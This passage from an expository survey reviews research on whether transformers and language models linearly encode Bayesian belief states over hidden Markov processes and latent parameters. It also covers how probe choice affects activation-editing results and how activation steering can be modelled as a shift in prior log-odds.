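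*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024), a later paper by members of the same group, argues more generally that activations should contain a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that is enough to forecast the next item. This can be a set of counts or averages for exchangeable data, or the posterior over the hypotheses when there is a finite list of them.

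They trained three-layer transformers on several kinds of data. With numbers from a normal distribution of unknown mean and spread, probes recovered the averages and also the moments of the posterior, even when the test data came from a different prior. Probes of the activations after the tenth number recovered that number almost perfectly but the previous nine only roughly, so the probe was probably not working from a stored record like the one in the example of the ten tosses. In another task, the data were points scattered inside one of 784 possible rectangles on a regular grid, and the probe's accuracy was 87.3 per cent after 20 points and 99.5 per cent after 50.

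For coin tosses, the counts of heads and tails are such a statistic, so the machine with two counters fits the theory just as well as the one with a grid of weights.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied hidden Markov models, in which the hidden quantity changes as the sequence unfolds. They call the posterior over the current hidden state the belief state and write it as a list of probabilities η. For each token x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. After token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state

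η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit, starting at an unknown point in the cycle. Before any token, the three starting points are equally probable. If the first token is 1, it could be the fixed 1 or the random bit, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The second token is therefore the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second token is also 1, it must be the random bit, so the third is certain to be 0.

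Different belief states can give the same forecast for the next token. At the start of a sequence, and also after a 1 followed by a 0, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the probability that the next two tokens are both 0 is 1/6 at the start and zero after the 1 and 0. A predictor that kept only its next-token forecast could not distinguish these two states.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The process's belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. A linear probe on the 64 activations of the final layer reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the probe could do no better than place every point at the centre, so the pattern was not an artefact of the fitting.

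In a second process, two random bits precede a third that is 1 only if they differ. Many of the process's 36 belief states give the same next-token forecast. The distances between decoded beliefs matched those between true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched those between next-token forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer had therefore retained information that matters only for predicting tokens after the next one. The probe needed the activations of all the layers together to find this information.

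Shai and colleagues state that they did not test whether the network uses these representations for Bayesian updating. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) offers one account of how a transformer could build these representations, in which attention moves information within the triangle of possible beliefs.

The hidden state in these experiments is not part of the latent parameter θ, just as the hidden state of the economy that Al-Najjar and Shmaya describe is not. In the ergodic decomposition, θ would identify the process, and each of these transformers was trained on data from only one process.

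### Which process, and which state

*The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) adds the missing hidden parameter, θ. All three researchers work at Simplex, the research organisation with which Shai and Riechers were also affiliated in the earlier study. For each sequence, a random draw selects one of several hidden Markov models, which then generates every token. A good predictor must infer both which model was selected and that model's current state.

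We can make the two inferences together with Bayes' rule by putting the hidden states of all the processes in one list. The probability of each state is w, the posterior probability of its process, times b, the probability of the state given that process. If a three-state process has w = 0.8 and b = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), its entries in the list are 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16, and the other processes share the remaining 0.2. After each new token, we multiply each process's entries by that process's matrix for that token, then divide the whole list by its sum, which shifts weight to the processes that gave the token a higher probability.

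This determines a shape that a linear probe should find. Beliefs about the states of a three-state process lie in a triangle. Multiplying them by w shrinks the triangle towards a point, so as w varies between 0 and 1 the beliefs fill a cone with a triangular base. As evidence accumulates for one process, the beliefs about its states move to the base of their cone, and the beliefs about the other process's states move to the tip of theirs. Ray and colleagues call this a telescoping geometry.

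A four-layer transformer was trained on an equal mixture of two versions of Mess3 that use the same three tokens, so no single token identifies the active version. On held-out sequences, a linear probe recovered the six probabilities with an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network, and both cones appeared. The six probabilities vary in five dimensions and the next-token forecast varies in only two, so the activations again contained more information than the next-token forecast required.

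A process's three decoded probabilities sum to w, so the same probe recovers the posterior over θ. This is the most direct evidence here that a network encodes a distribution over a latent parameter, although θ has only two values. Topics should behave similarly, since *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) describes a random topic model as the simplest source of this mixed kind.

Ray and colleagues point out that a network could store w and b separately, which would hold the same information in a shape other than cones. The predicted cones emerged most cleanly in networks with small initial weights. A coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1 would require infinitely many cones, though the posterior would still depend only on the counts of heads and tails. Ray and colleagues leave open whether a network stores such a posterior or computes what it needs from the counts.

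### Editing the encoding

If a network uses a belief state, changing the encoded belief should change the forecast to the one that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tests this on the Mess3 transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained. It compares an ordinary least-squares probe with a ridge probe, which penalises large weights, and with distributed alignment search, which picks directions by their effect on the forecasts, regardless of how well they decode the belief. The table gives mean squared errors. The steering error compares the forecast after the edit with the correct forecast for the new belief.

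| Method | Decoding error | Steering error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe decoded the beliefs best by far, but editing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the forecasts. The reason lies in how least squares assigns weights. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations, the probe's weight is

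covariance with the target ÷ (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for an ordinary probe. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and another has variance 0.000001 and covariance 0.00001. The ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.5 and 10. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.001. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5 per cent of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Changing the activations in that direction changes what the probe reads without changing what the network does.

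The ordinary probe also decoded new sequences better than the ridge probe did, so testing on them did not expose the problem. An intervention is therefore still needed even when a probe is highly accurate on held-out data.

The ridge probe's success is weaker evidence than it appears that the network uses the belief state. In Mess3, the belief state and the next-token forecast determine each other through a linear map. Emneby and colleagues edited the activations just before the output, where setting the belief state is equivalent to setting the forecast directly.

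*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a related experiment on a small transformer that separately encodes its beliefs about interacting agents. Researchers replaced the encoded belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. The network's new forecasts matched the Bayesian forecasts for that sequence almost as closely as its normal forecasts matched those for the actual sequence. Blending the two beliefs in different proportions also worked, which suggests the network had learned a general relationship between beliefs and forecasts.

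### Hidden Markov sequences in language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The prompts were sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the hidden Markov model.

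They then edited the activations at the last ten positions to match a different belief. In the last third of the layers, this moved the forecasts to those implied by the new belief, while inserting an unrelated belief did not. The edits used a map fitted from beliefs to activations, the reverse of an ordinary probe. This avoids the problem with ordinary probes because fitting the map doesn't require dividing by the small variance of a quiet direction.

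The main rival explanation is that the edit works only through the next-token forecast. That forecast is a linear function of the belief state, so inserting a new belief also inserts a new forecast. Balcells and colleagues tried edits that changed the belief but left the next-token forecast unchanged. Probes on later layers could still detect the change, but it is unresolved whether it influenced predictions of later tokens. One could test this with the process that repeats 0, 1, random bit, where replacing the starting belief with the belief after 10 should leave the next-token forecast at 1/2 but make it impossible for the next two tokens to both be 0.

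A network might also forecast well without tracking a belief state. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state hidden Markov model and found that its attention focused on a few recent tokens. Its output weights almost exactly matched those of the best linear predictor that uses only the last eight tokens. When hidden states change often, older tokens carry little information, so such a predictor can come close to the Bayesian forecast without updating a posterior.

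Dai and colleagues also compared 12 pretrained language models with a range of known algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models, and no single algorithm matched the language models' forecasts in every case. They found information in the language models' earlier layers that later computation bypassed, which is another case where information can be decoded from a network but is not used.

### Steering as a change of prior

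Researchers can calculate the correct belief for artificial sequences. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply the language of belief to ordinary prompts, where no correct belief is available. Activation steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Their vector is the model's average activations on one set of examples minus its average on a contrasting set.

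Their model has two hypotheses, a concept c, such as a psychopathic persona, and its complement. Examples in the prompt provide evidence for c, while steering changes the prior. The log-odds of c are

a × m + b + γN^(1 − α)

where N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering and b is the log prior odds without steering. The constant a measures how strongly steering acts, γ measures the weight of the examples, and α makes each further example count for less.

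The formula predicts that steering and examples add up in log-odds, which makes their joint effect on the probability very uneven. Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5. With no examples, steering of strength 1 raises the probability of c from 0.002 to 0.018. With nine examples, the same steering raises it from 0.18 to 0.62. The probability reaches 1/2 when

N = (−(a × m + b)/γ)^(1/(1 − α))

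which is 16 examples without steering and about 7 with it.

The main tests used five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each prompt contained up to 128 statements, each with the persona's "Yes" or "No" answer, followed by a new statement. The persona would answer "Yes" to half the statements, so a general tendency to say yes could not produce the results. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona, then predicted the answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fit.

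The average correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also predicted the number of examples needed to reach even odds, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97 for the three smaller models. The correlation was 0.96 on a task where the prompt taught new meanings for the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative", and 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to endorse.

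These predictions are good for average behaviour, because each fitted value is a mean over 100 random prompts. They hold only for moderate steering. Very strong steering pushed the answers back towards 50 per cent, even after many examples, whereas an extreme prior should push them towards 0 or 100 per cent. Steering also worked only in one or a few layers, and had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

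The formula resembles Bayes' rule but does not follow from it. If the persona always gave the matching answer and its complement never did, one example would give certainty. Bigelow and colleagues instead treat each example as limited evidence. Their formula for the evidence also covers non-matching answers, although the experiments did not include any. With b = γ = 1 and no steering, it assigns a probability of 0.087 to a matching answer followed by a non-matching one, and 0.134 to the reverse order. The forecasts are therefore not exchangeable, so no prior over a fixed rate of matching answers reproduces them.

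The steering experiments show that later layers respond to the added vector, which a probe alone could not show. But the vector need not represent a prior. Changing the prior and adding a fixed amount of evidence both add a constant to the log-odds, so the fit would be the same in either case. A network could also produce the same S-shaped curves without a belief of any kind, if it adds up features that favour the persona and converts the total into a probability, and steering adds to one of those features.

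Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to answer probabilities, not to activations, so examples in the prompt could act through different directions from the one that steering uses. If examples and steering both act on a single encoded belief, activations along the steering direction should rise with N^(1 − α) as examples accumulate, and cancelling that rise should cancel the effect of the examples.
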